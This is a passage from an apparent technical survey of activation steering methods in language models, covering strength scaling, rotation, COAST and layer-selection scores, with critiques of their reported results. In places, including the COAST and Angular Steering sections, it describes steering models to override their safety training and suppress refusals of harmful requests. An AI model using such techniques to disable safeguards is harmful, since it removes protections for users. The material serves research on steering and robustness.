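Differences in scale call for another remedy. The length, or norm, of an activation varies between layers and between models, so a push of 10 may be large in one place and negligible in another. The simplest correction is to express the strength as a fraction c of the activation's norm, written ‖h‖:

h ← h + c‖h‖u

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this rule with the typical norm at each layer to compare models of different sizes. Xenos and colleagues use each token's own norm instead. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sweeps over α but also reports the relative strength, so that readers can compare settings across layers and models.

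The fraction c still needs a value, and c = 1 is usually a poor starting point. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that handles images and text. The model's average activation norm at layers 22 to 24 ranged from about 244 to 391, while the steering vectors had norms between 33 and 59. A push of one full activation norm would have been about seven times as large as the contrast in the data, so the researchers used the steering vector's norm as the unit. At these layers, a fraction of about one seventh would have had nearly the same effect.

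A relative strength does not transfer reliably between layers either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its pushes to the activation norm and tried the same set of coefficients at several depths. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, and at layer 24 the same coefficients made the text incoherent. At a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed larger coefficients than any in the set. Scaling by the norm puts strengths into comparable units, but it does not account for differences in how much disturbance layers tolerate.

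### Rotating towards a target angle

Most current models rescale activations before each block of a layer and before computing the logits. Each block's input therefore depends on the activation's direction, not its length. This suggests controlling the direction, measured by the cosine between the activation and the steering vector. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

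To reach a target cosine γ without changing the norm, the operator rotates the activation:

h ← ‖h‖ · (γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here w is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to u. Take u = (1, 0) and an activation of (3, 4), which has norm 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with u. Rotating it to a target cosine of 0.8 gives (4, 3). An activation ten times as long, (30, 40), rotates to (40, 30), which also has a cosine of 0.8. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise the first cosine to 0.71 and the second to only 0.61. Rotation to a target therefore corrects for both the scale and the starting angle, but γ still has to be chosen.

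*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within one fixed plane for the whole model. The method computes a difference-of-means vector at many points in the network and uses the vector most similar to the others as the first axis. The second axis follows the main direction in which these vectors vary from layer to layer. The user chooses an angle in this plane but doesn't have to select a layer, because the method applies the rotation before every block.

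They tested target angles around a full circle, in steps of 10 degrees, on six models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The models' tendency to decline harmful requests varied with the angle, though least in Gemma-2-9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models. The two smallest models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations already leaning towards the behaviour, largely prevented this, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on general benchmarks still dropped at angles between 160 and 280 degrees.

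Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that their choice of plane is a heuristic that may not suit every behaviour or model, and later comparisons support that caution. When Xenos and colleagues steered three models towards basic emotions, Angular Steering scored between 18 and 27 out of 100, barely above the unsteered models' 17 to 23. Ordinary difference-of-means steering scored between 59 and 79. They were testing Angular Steering as a rival to their own method, but modest differences in tuning are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

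### Separating angle from norm

Rotation is based on the assumptions that an activation's direction represents the concept and that the activation's norm should stay fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests these assumptions separately on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Simple classifiers trained to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well when given only the direction of an activation as when given the full activation. Those given only the norm did little better than chance. These concepts therefore lie almost entirely in the direction.

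Addition can reach a target cosine with the steering vector, just as rotation can, if α is calculated separately for each token. Suppose the steering vector lies along the first axis and the target cosine is 0.8. Rotation moves the activation (3, 4) to (4, 3), while addition moves it to (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction but is a third longer. Aparin and Gaintseva compared these two edits at cosines from 0.1 to 0.7. At high targets, rotation with a fixed norm raised perplexity much more than addition, which let the norm grow, and it also lowered MMLU scores more.

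They then varied the norm directly by multiplying the rotated activation by a factor β. At a target cosine of 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the steered concept varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best value may be higher.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context. But multiplying the whole activation by β does not change the ratio of concept to context. A simpler explanation may be that a longer activation changes less when later layers add their outputs to it. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

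On this account, the operator sets an angle, which controls the behaviour, and a norm, which affects the quality of the text, instead of a single α. These settings are easier to interpret, but there are more of them. Aparin and Gaintseva offer no rule for choosing β, and they steered every model at one fixed layer, three quarters of the way through.

### COAST: reaching the angle with less damage

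In a space with thousands of dimensions, many points have the same cosine with the steering direction, so a target cosine does not determine where the activation should end up. If the steering direction is the north pole of a globe, the target fixes a latitude, and ordinary rotation moves the activation along its meridian to the nearest point on that latitude. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that the nearest point is not always the least harmful, because a change in some directions disturbs far more of what the model represents than an equal change in others.

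Their method, COAST, works with activations scaled to norm 1. It looks for the point x that has the target cosine and minimises

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of general web text. It penalizes changes more heavily in directions where activations usually have large components, including the direction of the shared offset.

If h = (0, 0.8, 0.6), the steering direction is (1, 0, 0) and the target cosine is 0.6, ordinary rotation gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). With squared changes weighted by 100 for the second coordinate and 1 for the third, the total penalty for those two coordinates is about 2.6. The point (0.6, 0.78, 0.18) has the same cosine but a penalty of only about 0.2, because it changes the second coordinate less and the third more. If all directions have equal weight, ordinary rotation gives the point with the lowest penalty.

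COAST starts from the rotated point and moves along the latitude in the direction that reduces the damage fastest. Nguyen and colleagues took a single step in all their experiments. They applied the edit before every block, using a direction computed separately for each one, so this method doesn't require choosing a layer either.

COAST was tested on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by trying to override their safety training, and general ability was measured on six small benchmarks. Its success rate was up to 30% higher than Angular Steering's, and its accuracy was up to 20% higher than additive steering's at the same success rate. On Gemma-2-9B, additive steering lost 10% to 20% of its accuracy to reach a success rate of 30% to 40%, while Angular Steering kept its accuracy but succeeded less than 10% of the time.

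The comparison with ordinary rotation is more informative because the two methods differ only in the weighting by Σ. The figures below are percentages, averaged over target angles from 0 to 180 degrees.

| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
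| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The differences are small and do not all favour COAST, so most of its lead over the older methods seems to come from rotating towards a target with a separate direction at each place, and little from the weighting. Angular Steering had to use one direction throughout. The additive baseline used whole-number coefficients at every block, and a well-tuned addition at a single layer might have done less harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that tuning the step size more finely would help where COAST fell behind.

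The damage measure may be more useful than the correction. In Qwen2.5-14B, across different strengths of additive steering and COAST, the correlation between measured damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. If this relation also holds in other models, an operator could use the measure to rule out harmful settings before running a full set of tests.

The operator still has to choose the target angle. In their tests, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the cosine of this angle by the absolute value of each token's original cosine, to spare tokens unrelated to the behaviour. Because the chosen cosine lies between −1 and 1, this rule can shrink an alignment or reverse its sign but cannot increase its size. The results are therefore evidence about weakening or reversing a behaviour, and an operator who wants to strengthen one would need a different rule for the target.

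## Ranking layers from the training examples

Angular Steering and COAST edit the activation before every block, so they don't require a choice of layer. Most operators still add a vector at one layer or a few, and finding those layers by sweep takes a steered run for each candidate. Building a difference-of-means vector already involves running the model on contrasting examples, and each run passes through every layer. By saving the activations from these runs, the operator can score all the layers before steering, which takes less compute than a sweep.

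The discriminability index d′ measures how cleanly the two groups of examples separate. LayerNavigator measures both this separation and how well the individual pairs agree, while TopoSteer measures how widely the pairs differ from one another. These scores can rank the same layers in opposite orders, yet choosing a layer by any one of them often works.

### The discriminability index

Braun and colleagues introduced d′ to predict which datasets would steer well at a fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues compute d′ at every layer and steer at the layer where it is highest.

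The calculation places each training activation h on the line that runs through the two group averages. With m as the midpoint between the averages and v as the steering vector, the position on the line is

κ = 2 (h − m)·v / ‖v‖²

The factor of 2 puts the average without the behaviour at −1 and the average with it at +1. The index is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

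d′ = |mean κ with the behaviour − mean κ without it| / √(½ (variance with + variance without))

On the training examples the distance is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. A pooled standard deviation of 0.65 gives d′ ≈ 3.1, and one of 2 gives d′ = 1. If both groups follow bell curves, a cut at the midpoint misclassifies about 6% of examples in the first case and 31% in the second. The length of v cancels out, so d′ can be compared across layers whose activations differ greatly in size.

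Hundia and colleagues compared two shortcuts based on this ranking with their full sweep of 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, one for each strength. Trying the top three layers and keeping the one that does best on validation questions takes 15. The table shows how much of the sweep's improvement over the unsteered model each shortcut recovered, as a median over 15 combinations of behaviour and model.

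| Activations used to build the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written answers: average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Written answers: last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Written answers: last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The ranking chose poorly in some cases, which the medians don't show. In multiple choice, the top-ranked layer recovered less than two thirds of the improvement in five of the 15 cases. Hallucination was the hardest behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the top-ranked layer raised it from 32% to 72% of answers, while the best layer reached 96%. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the top-ranked layer lowered sycophancy by four percentage points, although the full sweep had raised it by only two.

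For written answers, the researchers had to make new pairs. They gave the model each of 128 training prompts twice, instructing it once to show the behaviour and once to show its opposite, and kept both responses. A small OpenAI model judged the steered answers for behaviour and fluency. The researchers discarded any setting that made more than a few of 32 answers disfluent, because the judge could otherwise count nonsense as hallucination.

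No single token in a written answer holds the choice, so the result depends on which activations are averaged. Averaging over the whole response gave the most reliable ranking. Vectors from the last response token steered less well even at their best layer, and d′ was often not highest at that layer. On Gemma, steering at the best layer raised the hallucination score from 0.24 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while steering at the layer with the highest d′ left it at 0.24. The last token's activation may mostly reflect how the response ends, even though the token has access to everything before it. Two groups of responses can separate cleanly by their endings without giving a useful steering direction.

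The index removes most of the search over layers but does not narrow the search over strengths. The operator still tries several values of α at each shortlisted layer, with a judge if the answers are free text. The researchers also excluded the first ten layers from the start, because earlier work had found little effect there. Their main comparisons are with the full sweep and the unsteered model, so they do not show how well an arbitrary middle layer would have done with the same five strengths.

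### From groups of examples to single answers

An operator would also want a way to check whether steering worked on a particular answer without using a judge. Hundia and colleagues tested whether κ could be used for this. They steered the model at the layer with the highest d′, then ran the finished text through the unsteered model to compute κ, the answer's position on the line. A positive κ should mean that the answer shows the behaviour. They measured how well κ predicted this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance.

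In multiple choice, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination on all three models, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. The first three behaviours had a maximum d′ of roughly 5 to 10, against 1.7 to 2.5 for the other two. Weak separation is probably only part of the explanation, because under the bell-curve assumption a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5 should still be enough to sort 80% to 90% of the training examples correctly. A result near chance suggests that the activations behind new answers are distributed differently from those in the training pairs.

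With written answers, the prediction was unreliable however the researchers built the vector. They point to differences from multiple choice, which has a small fixed set of answers, a single token to read, and no drift over a long response. A written answer might flatter the user in its first sentence and correct them in the third, which would put its average position near zero whatever the judge decided. The researchers also have to convert the judge's graded score to a yes or no before comparing it with the sign of κ.

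Choosing a layer tolerates more error than classifying a single answer, which must fall on the correct side of zero. Layer choice pools hundreds of examples, so individual errors partly cancel, and it only requires good layers to score above bad ones. A high d′ is therefore a reason to try a layer, but it doesn't replace reading what the model writes when steered at that layer.

### LayerNavigator: separation plus agreement

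Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, set out to choose several layers at once. Steering at more than one layer can give stronger control, but the number of combinations grows quickly: a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three. LayerNavigator gives each layer its own score and takes the highest ones, using

S = D + C

D measures separation. After rescaling each coordinate to a standard spread, it is the share of the variance along the steering vector that comes from the gap between the two groups:

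D = (variance between groups along v) / (total variance along v)

For groups of equal size, this is d′ in another form. If the gap between the averages is g and the pooled standard deviation is s, the variance between groups is g²/4 and the total is g²/4 + s². Since d′ = g/s,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

A d′ of 3.1 corresponds to D ≈ 0.7. D rises whenever d′ does, so the two would rank layers identically if both used the same activations, but the rescaling can make their rankings differ.

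C measures how closely the pairs of examples agree on a direction. It is the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair. If two pairs differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3), the steering vector is their average, (2, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.55 with that vector, so C is 0.55. Differences of (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have the same average but give a C of 0.97. This term is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that steering is more likely to succeed when pairs agree on a direction.

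Sun and colleagues report that their method aligns the model with the target behaviours better than existing selection strategies do, with no extra data and negligible extra computing. The operator still decides how many layers to steer and how strongly. The method also scores every layer in the unsteered model, so the scores do not account for how steering one layer changes the activations that all later layers receive.

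Le and Le (2026) ran a separate test of LayerNavigator in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. They steered at every layer to find the best one, then measured how many layers away LayerNavigator's choice was. For difference-of-means vectors on three models and three behaviours, the choice was within two layers of the best in eight of nine cases and 23 layers away in the ninth.

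They then altered the wording of every training example, using synonyms, changed characters and substituted words selected to make steering fail while keeping the meaning close. With vectors and scores rebuilt from the altered text, the choice moved further from the best layer in seven of the nine cases. On Qwen3-14B, the average distance grew from one or two layers to between 9 and 17. This is harsher than ordinary variation in wording, because the changes targeted steering. It does show that a layer's score depends on the phrasing of the examples as well as on the behaviour. Distance is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a layer several steps away may steer almost as well. (Thai Le, one of the two researchers, later co-wrote the paper on TopoSteer, a competitor to LayerNavigator.)

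### TopoSteer: the spread of the differences

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pairs, subtracting the two activations in each pair to get a difference vector. The average of these vectors is the steering vector. TopoSteer treats the difference vectors at each layer as points and scores the layer by the length of their minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines between points that connects them all. It steers at the layers with the longest trees.

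Suppose three pairs differ by (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) at one layer, and by (2, 2), (2, 0) and (2, −2) at another. The tree joins neighbouring differences, so its length is 2 at the first layer and 4 at the second. The steering vector is (2, 0) at both layers. TopoSteer ranks the second layer higher, but LayerNavigator's agreement term is lower there, at 0.80 compared with 0.93 at the first.

Moving every point by the same amount leaves the tree unchanged, so the score doesn't depend directly on the size of the average difference. But TopoSteer divides each coordinate by its spread across all the examples before building the tree. A wider gap between the groups increases that spread and shrinks the cloud of points, so greater separation can only lower the score.

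The conflict with separability follows from a short calculation. Keep the group averages fixed and multiply each example's deviation from its group average by σ. With L as the tree length at σ = 1, and B and W as the between-group and within-group variation along the steering vector,

tree length = σL  and  D = B / (B + σ²W)

As σ grows, the tree gets longer and D falls. In a two-dimensional example with 40 pairs, raising σ from 0.6 to 2.4 lengthens the tree from 4.8 to 19.2 and lowers D from 0.98 to 0.78.

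This proves that the two scores can disagree, but it does not explain why a longer tree should mark a better layer. There is good reason to expect the reverse, because if the pairs differ widely, their average describes each of them less well. Nguyen and colleagues warn about one version of this problem, in which a tree is long because a single line connects two separate clusters, and the average points into the empty space between them. They therefore also report the longest line's share of the tree's length.

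Their own data contain such a split. The answer that shows the behaviour is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the rest, so each difference includes the gap between the two words, with opposite signs in the two halves. The gap cancels in the average and so does not harm the vector, but it splits the differences into two groups of 350 pairs. When the researchers removed the Yes/No direction in Llama-8B, TopoSteer's five highest-ranked layers for one behaviour stayed the same, so the answer format does not seem to drive the ranking there.

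The method may succeed partly because it avoids early layers, where adding a vector does little. In the researchers' layer-by-layer plots for conscientiousness in Llama-8B, the points start close together and spread out with depth, so a preference for long trees would favor later layers.

### Recounting the comparison

The team tested six behaviours on five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built the vectors from about 700 pairs per behaviour and measured the probability of the target answer on 100 held-out questions. Each method chose one, two or three layers, and every chosen layer received its own vector at α = 1. This gives 15 combinations of model and number of layers.

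The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 combinations, tied in one and lost in four. TopoSteer has two variants. The main one, which the theory describes, uses the difference vectors after the coordinate rescaling explained above. It won seven, tied one and lost seven. The other also scales each vector to length 1, so only its direction counts. This variant alone matches the reported record, and so does taking the better variant in each combination.

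The size of the differences is more informative than the number of wins. The table shows the average reported probability of the target answer, in percent, first over all the combinations and then without Qwen2.5-3B.

| Choice of layers | All five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| Highest D alone | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| Random, from the middle third | 77.5 | 81.2 |
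| LayerNavigator | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| TopoSteer, main variant | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| TopoSteer, unit-length variant | 81.5 | 82.8 |

Choosing layers at random from the middle third already gives a good part of the benefit. LayerNavigator and the main variant of TopoSteer each improve on this by a little over one percentage point, with almost equal results. The unit-length variant has a clear lead across the five models, but nearly all of it comes from Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, it leads LayerNavigator by half a percentage point.

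On Qwen2.5-3B, the unit-length variant chose the last of the 36 layers for all six behaviours when it had to choose a single layer. Always steering at the last layer would have given the same result without computing any trees. If the vector is added after the last layer, only the final rescaling and the output matrix remain, so it shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the same direction for every question. In that case, the gain in average score may come from correcting a general lean towards one of the words, with little change in how the model treats the behaviour.

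Steering three layers also worsened this model's text, raising average perplexity from 4.8 to 8.6 with the unit-length variant and to 9.7 with LayerNavigator. Steering changed average MMLU accuracy only slightly across the models.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried choosing the layers one at a time. After each choice, they rebuilt the vectors and scores from the steered model, so that the next choice accounted for the steering already applied. This requires another pass over the training pairs for each layer. Across the ten combinations with two or three layers, the main variant beat LayerNavigator in four and the unit-length variant in six. The results with updated scores did not show which method was better.

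### Reading the answer from the middle of the model

All three scores describe how the examples are arranged at a layer, and none of them checks whether the rest of the model will respond to a push there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a measure tied more closely to the output. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and converts it straight into token scores. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct answer comes out on top:

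A(ℓ) = share of prompts whose highest logit, computed from the activation at layer ℓ, is the correct token

The correct token for "Paris is the capital of" is "France". The calculation needs no training and adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts.

The reasoning resembles the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which steering adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. If the later layers pass the activation on largely unchanged, adding v to the activation changes the output logits by roughly the logits that the lens computes from v. Steering then succeeds when those logits favour the target token. A high A(ℓ) indicates that the model already represents the concept this way at that layer.

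Billa tested the rule on five kinds of task in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The table gives the rise in the target token's probability at the layer each rule selects. The lens rule leaves out the final layer, where its readings are unreliable.

| Task | Best layer | Logit lens | Always second-to-last | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
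| Changing a word's form | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Completing an analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens found the best layer, or one almost as good, for every task. If the final layer is included in the comparison, the rule picks it for geography and loses nearly the whole effect. Always steering at the second-to-last layer did as well on three tasks and somewhat worse on two, so much of the lens's success in this model comes from choosing late layers. A(ℓ) still had a correlation of 0.51 with the steering effect after Billa controlled for layer number, so depth does not explain all of it.

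The last column matters for every score based on separation. The classifier separated the groups of activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, yet steering at early layers had no effect. With 2,304 coordinates, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups, whether or not the model uses that direction. The index d′ is a stricter test because it measures separation only along the steering vector, but it still doesn't measure how later layers respond.

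The lens can also indicate whether a concept is worth steering. Billa built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia". On five models, the rank correlation between the highest A(ℓ) at any layer and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, using the 23 or 24 sets with usable results on each model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts whose A(ℓ) peaked above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 on the larger ones. Odd and even numbers were an exception, with a peak of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B. Steering had almost no effect on them because more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd" when Billa read the steering vector through the lens.

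The lens's main restriction is that the target has to be a single token. Hundia and colleagues note that no single token stands for sycophancy, hallucination or corrigibility, which rules out the lens for most of the behaviours in this literature. Billa suggests using the first token of a longer answer, or the total probability of a set of related tokens, but leaves a systematic test for later. In a demonstration with refusals, Billa used a separation score, ranking the layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts. The score tracked the steering effect closely across layers.

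The restriction also affects which layers work best. Billa had to steer Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, and the same change at layer 13 had no effect. But Panickssery and colleagues found that behaviours such as sycophancy responded best to steering in the middle layers of Llama 2. One plausible reason is that steering at a late layer can swap a single word, while changing the manner of a response requires steering earlier. A rule for choosing layers that was tested on factual completions may therefore fail on personality traits.

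### Why rival scores can all find usable layers

Several nearby layers often work well. The residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, so neighbouring layers hold similar information, and steering at either can have a similar effect. In multiple choice, the layer with the highest d′ was a median of only four percentage points short of the best layer. Two scores can rank different nearby layers first and both look successful.

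Much of layer selection also consists of avoiding layers that nobody would now choose. Hundia and colleagues ruled out the first ten layers before computing d′, and the random baseline for TopoSteer drew only from the middle third. Once such layers are excluded, even an uninformative score has a fair chance of picking a useful one. In some models the choice hardly matters. On Qwen2.5-7B, every method in the TopoSteer comparison, including random choice and no steering, averaged between 85% and 86%.

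Tuning the strength can hide a poor choice of layer. If steering at a layer has a weak effect at α = 1, raising α to 3 may give nearly the same result as steering at the best layer. This may be why separation looks useful in the tests by Hundia and colleagues, who tried five strengths at each layer, while the closely related D did no better than random choice in the TopoSteer comparison, where α was always 1. The two studies also used different models, behaviours and answer formats, so this explanation remains untested.

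A fixed strength can also exaggerate the difference between layers. The most striking case in the TopoSteer paper is conscientiousness on Qwen2.5-3B, steered at three layers. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the probability of the target answer fell from 69% without steering to 52%. The unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 85%. On a yes-or-no question, 52% is close to chance, so steering three middle layers at full strength could have disrupted the model. Three other middle layers, chosen at random and more widely spaced, left the score at 69%. Without a test of layers 21 to 23 at a lower strength, the comparison doesn't show whether the layers were a bad choice or the strength was too high.

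Nguyen and colleagues searched many combinations of topological measure, distance function and number of layers, and picked the best one for each model and behaviour after seeing the test results. The selected combinations equalled or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, but success is easy to find in hindsight when there are many scores to try. No single measure was best throughout, so the search offers little guidance to an operator who has to choose a score for a new behaviour before seeing the results.

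The evidence supports using these scores to shortlist layers. For behaviours in written answers, the three layers with the highest d′, computed from activations averaged over the response, have worked best so far. Comparing them at five strengths takes 15 steered runs. Adding a late layer and a randomly chosen middle layer would bring the total to 25 runs and show whether the ranking helped in that case.

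## Choosing layers for each prompt

LayerNavigator, TopoSteer and d′ choose layers for each behaviour and use the same ones for every prompt. Where to Steer, by Gadgil and colleagues, predicts a separate layer for each prompt. A later extension, W2S-Multi, predicts several layers and selects how many of them to use. Both beat a fixed choice in most tests, but they need many labelled examples for every behaviour. Much of W2S-Multi's advantage also seems to come from working out whether the right answer is "Yes" or "No".

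### Why the best layer can vary

Positive sentiment may involve concepts such as acting for a film or flavour for a restaurant, and a model may represent these concepts at different layers. Gadgil and colleagues support this idea with a tiny constructed model in which different inputs need steering at different layers.

The model's activations have two coordinates, (a, b). Between layers 1 and 2, the model replaces negative coordinates with zero. The behaviour score rises steadily with a, but it falls as b goes from 0 to 4, stays level until b reaches 12, and rises after that. The difference-of-means vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

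| Activation at layer 1 | Score, no steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

For the input at (1, −32), steering at layer 1 moves b to −38, which becomes zero anyway, so only the gain in a counts. Steering at layer 2 moves b from 0 to 4, which lowers the score. For the input at (1, 16), steering at layer 1 moves b to 10, which also lowers the score, while steering at layer 2 moves it to 20, which helps. In both cases, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering. The researchers picked the numbers to produce this result, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

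Researchers steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at every layer on questions about 13 behaviours. An oracle that picked the best layer for each question raised mean steerability by 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen, compared with using the best single layer for each behaviour. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from that single layer in Llama and 6.5 away in Qwen, which has 40 layers.

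No real selector should be expected to reach these figures, because the maximum over 32 or 40 layers reflects every quirk in how a question responds to steering, including those that nobody could predict from the question's text.

### Training a layer predictor

Gadgil and colleagues took their questions from Tan and colleagues' datasets and split them in the same proportions, with 400 per behaviour for training, 100 for validation and 500 for testing. They steered the model on each training question at every layer and labelled the question with the layer where the slope was steepest. On Llama, this takes 76,800 steered runs per behaviour (400 questions × 32 layers × 6 non-zero strengths).

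An embedding model from OpenAI then turned each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small neural network learned to predict the label from these numbers. The network could predict only layers that had been best for at least one training question, which left an average of 24 candidate layers in Llama and 35 in Qwen. For a new prompt, the system computes the embedding, predicts a layer and adds that layer's steering vector there.

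The table gives averages over the 13 behaviours. "Learned" vectors come from Learn to Steer, a method that trains a network to produce a new vector for each prompt.

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Positive slope, fixed layer | Positive slope, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference of means | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama, learned | 2.098 | 2.363 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
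| Qwen, difference of means | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen, learned | 1.888 | 2.071 | 87.5% | 91.8% |

With difference-of-means vectors, predicting the layer raised steerability by 19% on Llama, about a third of the oracle's gain, and by 12% on Qwen, about a seventh of the oracle's gain. The share of questions that steering failed to move in the intended direction fell from 25% to 15% on Llama, but only from 17% to 15% on Qwen.

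Adapting the vector helped more than adapting the layer. On both models, learned vectors at a fixed layer beat difference-of-means vectors at a predicted layer, though learned vectors at a predicted layer worked best.

The predictor can help even when it misses the best layer. On two datasets with full-sentence answers, it identified the best layer only 40% to 45% of the time, but a question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average. The advantage disappeared at the fourth. The researchers therefore relabelled each training question with whichever of its three best layers was most often the best across the dataset. This removed many rare labels and raised steerability slightly, from 1.502 to 1.538 on Llama and from 1.675 to 1.745 on Qwen.

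The results also depend on the embedding model. Replacing OpenAI's with BERT, an older open model, reduced the original method's gain over the fixed layer to 12% on Llama and 6% on Qwen.

Training the network takes less than a second, and using it adds less than half a second per prompt. The sweep that produces the labels took 7 hours per behaviour on Llama and 11 on Qwen, using one GPU. Gadgil and colleagues don't count the sweep as extra computation, because they used the same sweep to choose the fixed layer. An operator who wants only one layer can choose it with less computation, for example with a sweep over 50 questions or a shortlist based on d′, but neither method produces the per-question labels that Where to Steer needs.

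### Altered prompts, longer answers and a larger model

Gadgil and colleagues also tested the predictors on prompts that, unlike the training prompts, included an instruction for or against the behaviour. The instruction was in either the user's message or the system message, which sets the model's general role. With difference-of-means vectors, the predicted layer beat the fixed one in all eight combinations of model and instruction, by 12% to 47%. In a few cases, including narcissism and openness on Qwen, the average slope was negative with the fixed layer but positive with the predicted layers.

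Steering was hardest when the user's message contained instructions against the behaviour. Even with predicted layers, it failed to shift Llama in the intended direction on 26% of these questions, and Qwen on 29%. The tests reused the behaviours from training, so the results show that the method tolerates changed prompts, but not whether it transfers to new behaviours.

For full-sentence answers, the team used 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and 1,000 drawn from a safety dataset. They compared the log-probabilities of two prewritten answers, one truthful or safe and the other not. On Llama, predicted layers raised the average safety slope from −0.05 to 0.86, but steering still failed to move 44% of the questions the right way. For truthfulness, the share it failed to move barely changed, from 36% to 35%. (The paper prints identical average truthfulness slopes for Llama and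 Qwen, probably through a copying error.)

A model's preference between two given answers doesn't show what it would write. The team also generated text at α = 1 and had GPT-5.5 rate its fluency, repetition and coherence. Every average was above 4.5 out of 5, with or without steering. Steering at this strength therefore did little damage to the prose, but the ratings didn't measure whether the answers became safer or more truthful.

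The last check used Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. Predicting the layer raised steerability on the multiple-choice questions from 0.229 to 0.985, and the share of questions that moved the right way from 52% to 78%. Steering at the fixed layer hardly worked, so the fourfold gain reflects the weak baseline as much as the predictor. Learned vectors already scored 0.873 at a fixed layer, and predicting the layer raised this only to 0.982.

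### From one layer to several

Gadgil and colleagues briefly tried steering at more than one predicted layer. On Llama's multiple-choice questions, using the top two layers raised steerability from 1.502 to 1.746, but using the top three gave 1.611. With learned vectors, adding a second layer halved steerability. Each layer was steered at full strength, so the gain from the second layer may partly come from stronger steering overall.

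Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, also choose how many layers to steer for each prompt. They tested six traits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. For conscientiousness, the matching answer is "Yes" if the statement is about being tidy and "No" if it is about being irresponsible. The lift is the rise in the probability of the matching answer, counting only "Yes" and "No".

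For each trait, the team used 700 questions to build the vectors, 200 to train the selector and 100 to test it. In many test questions, the unsteered model already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99%, so there was little room for improvement. Excluding these questions left 350 of 600 on Llama and 120 of 600 on Aya.

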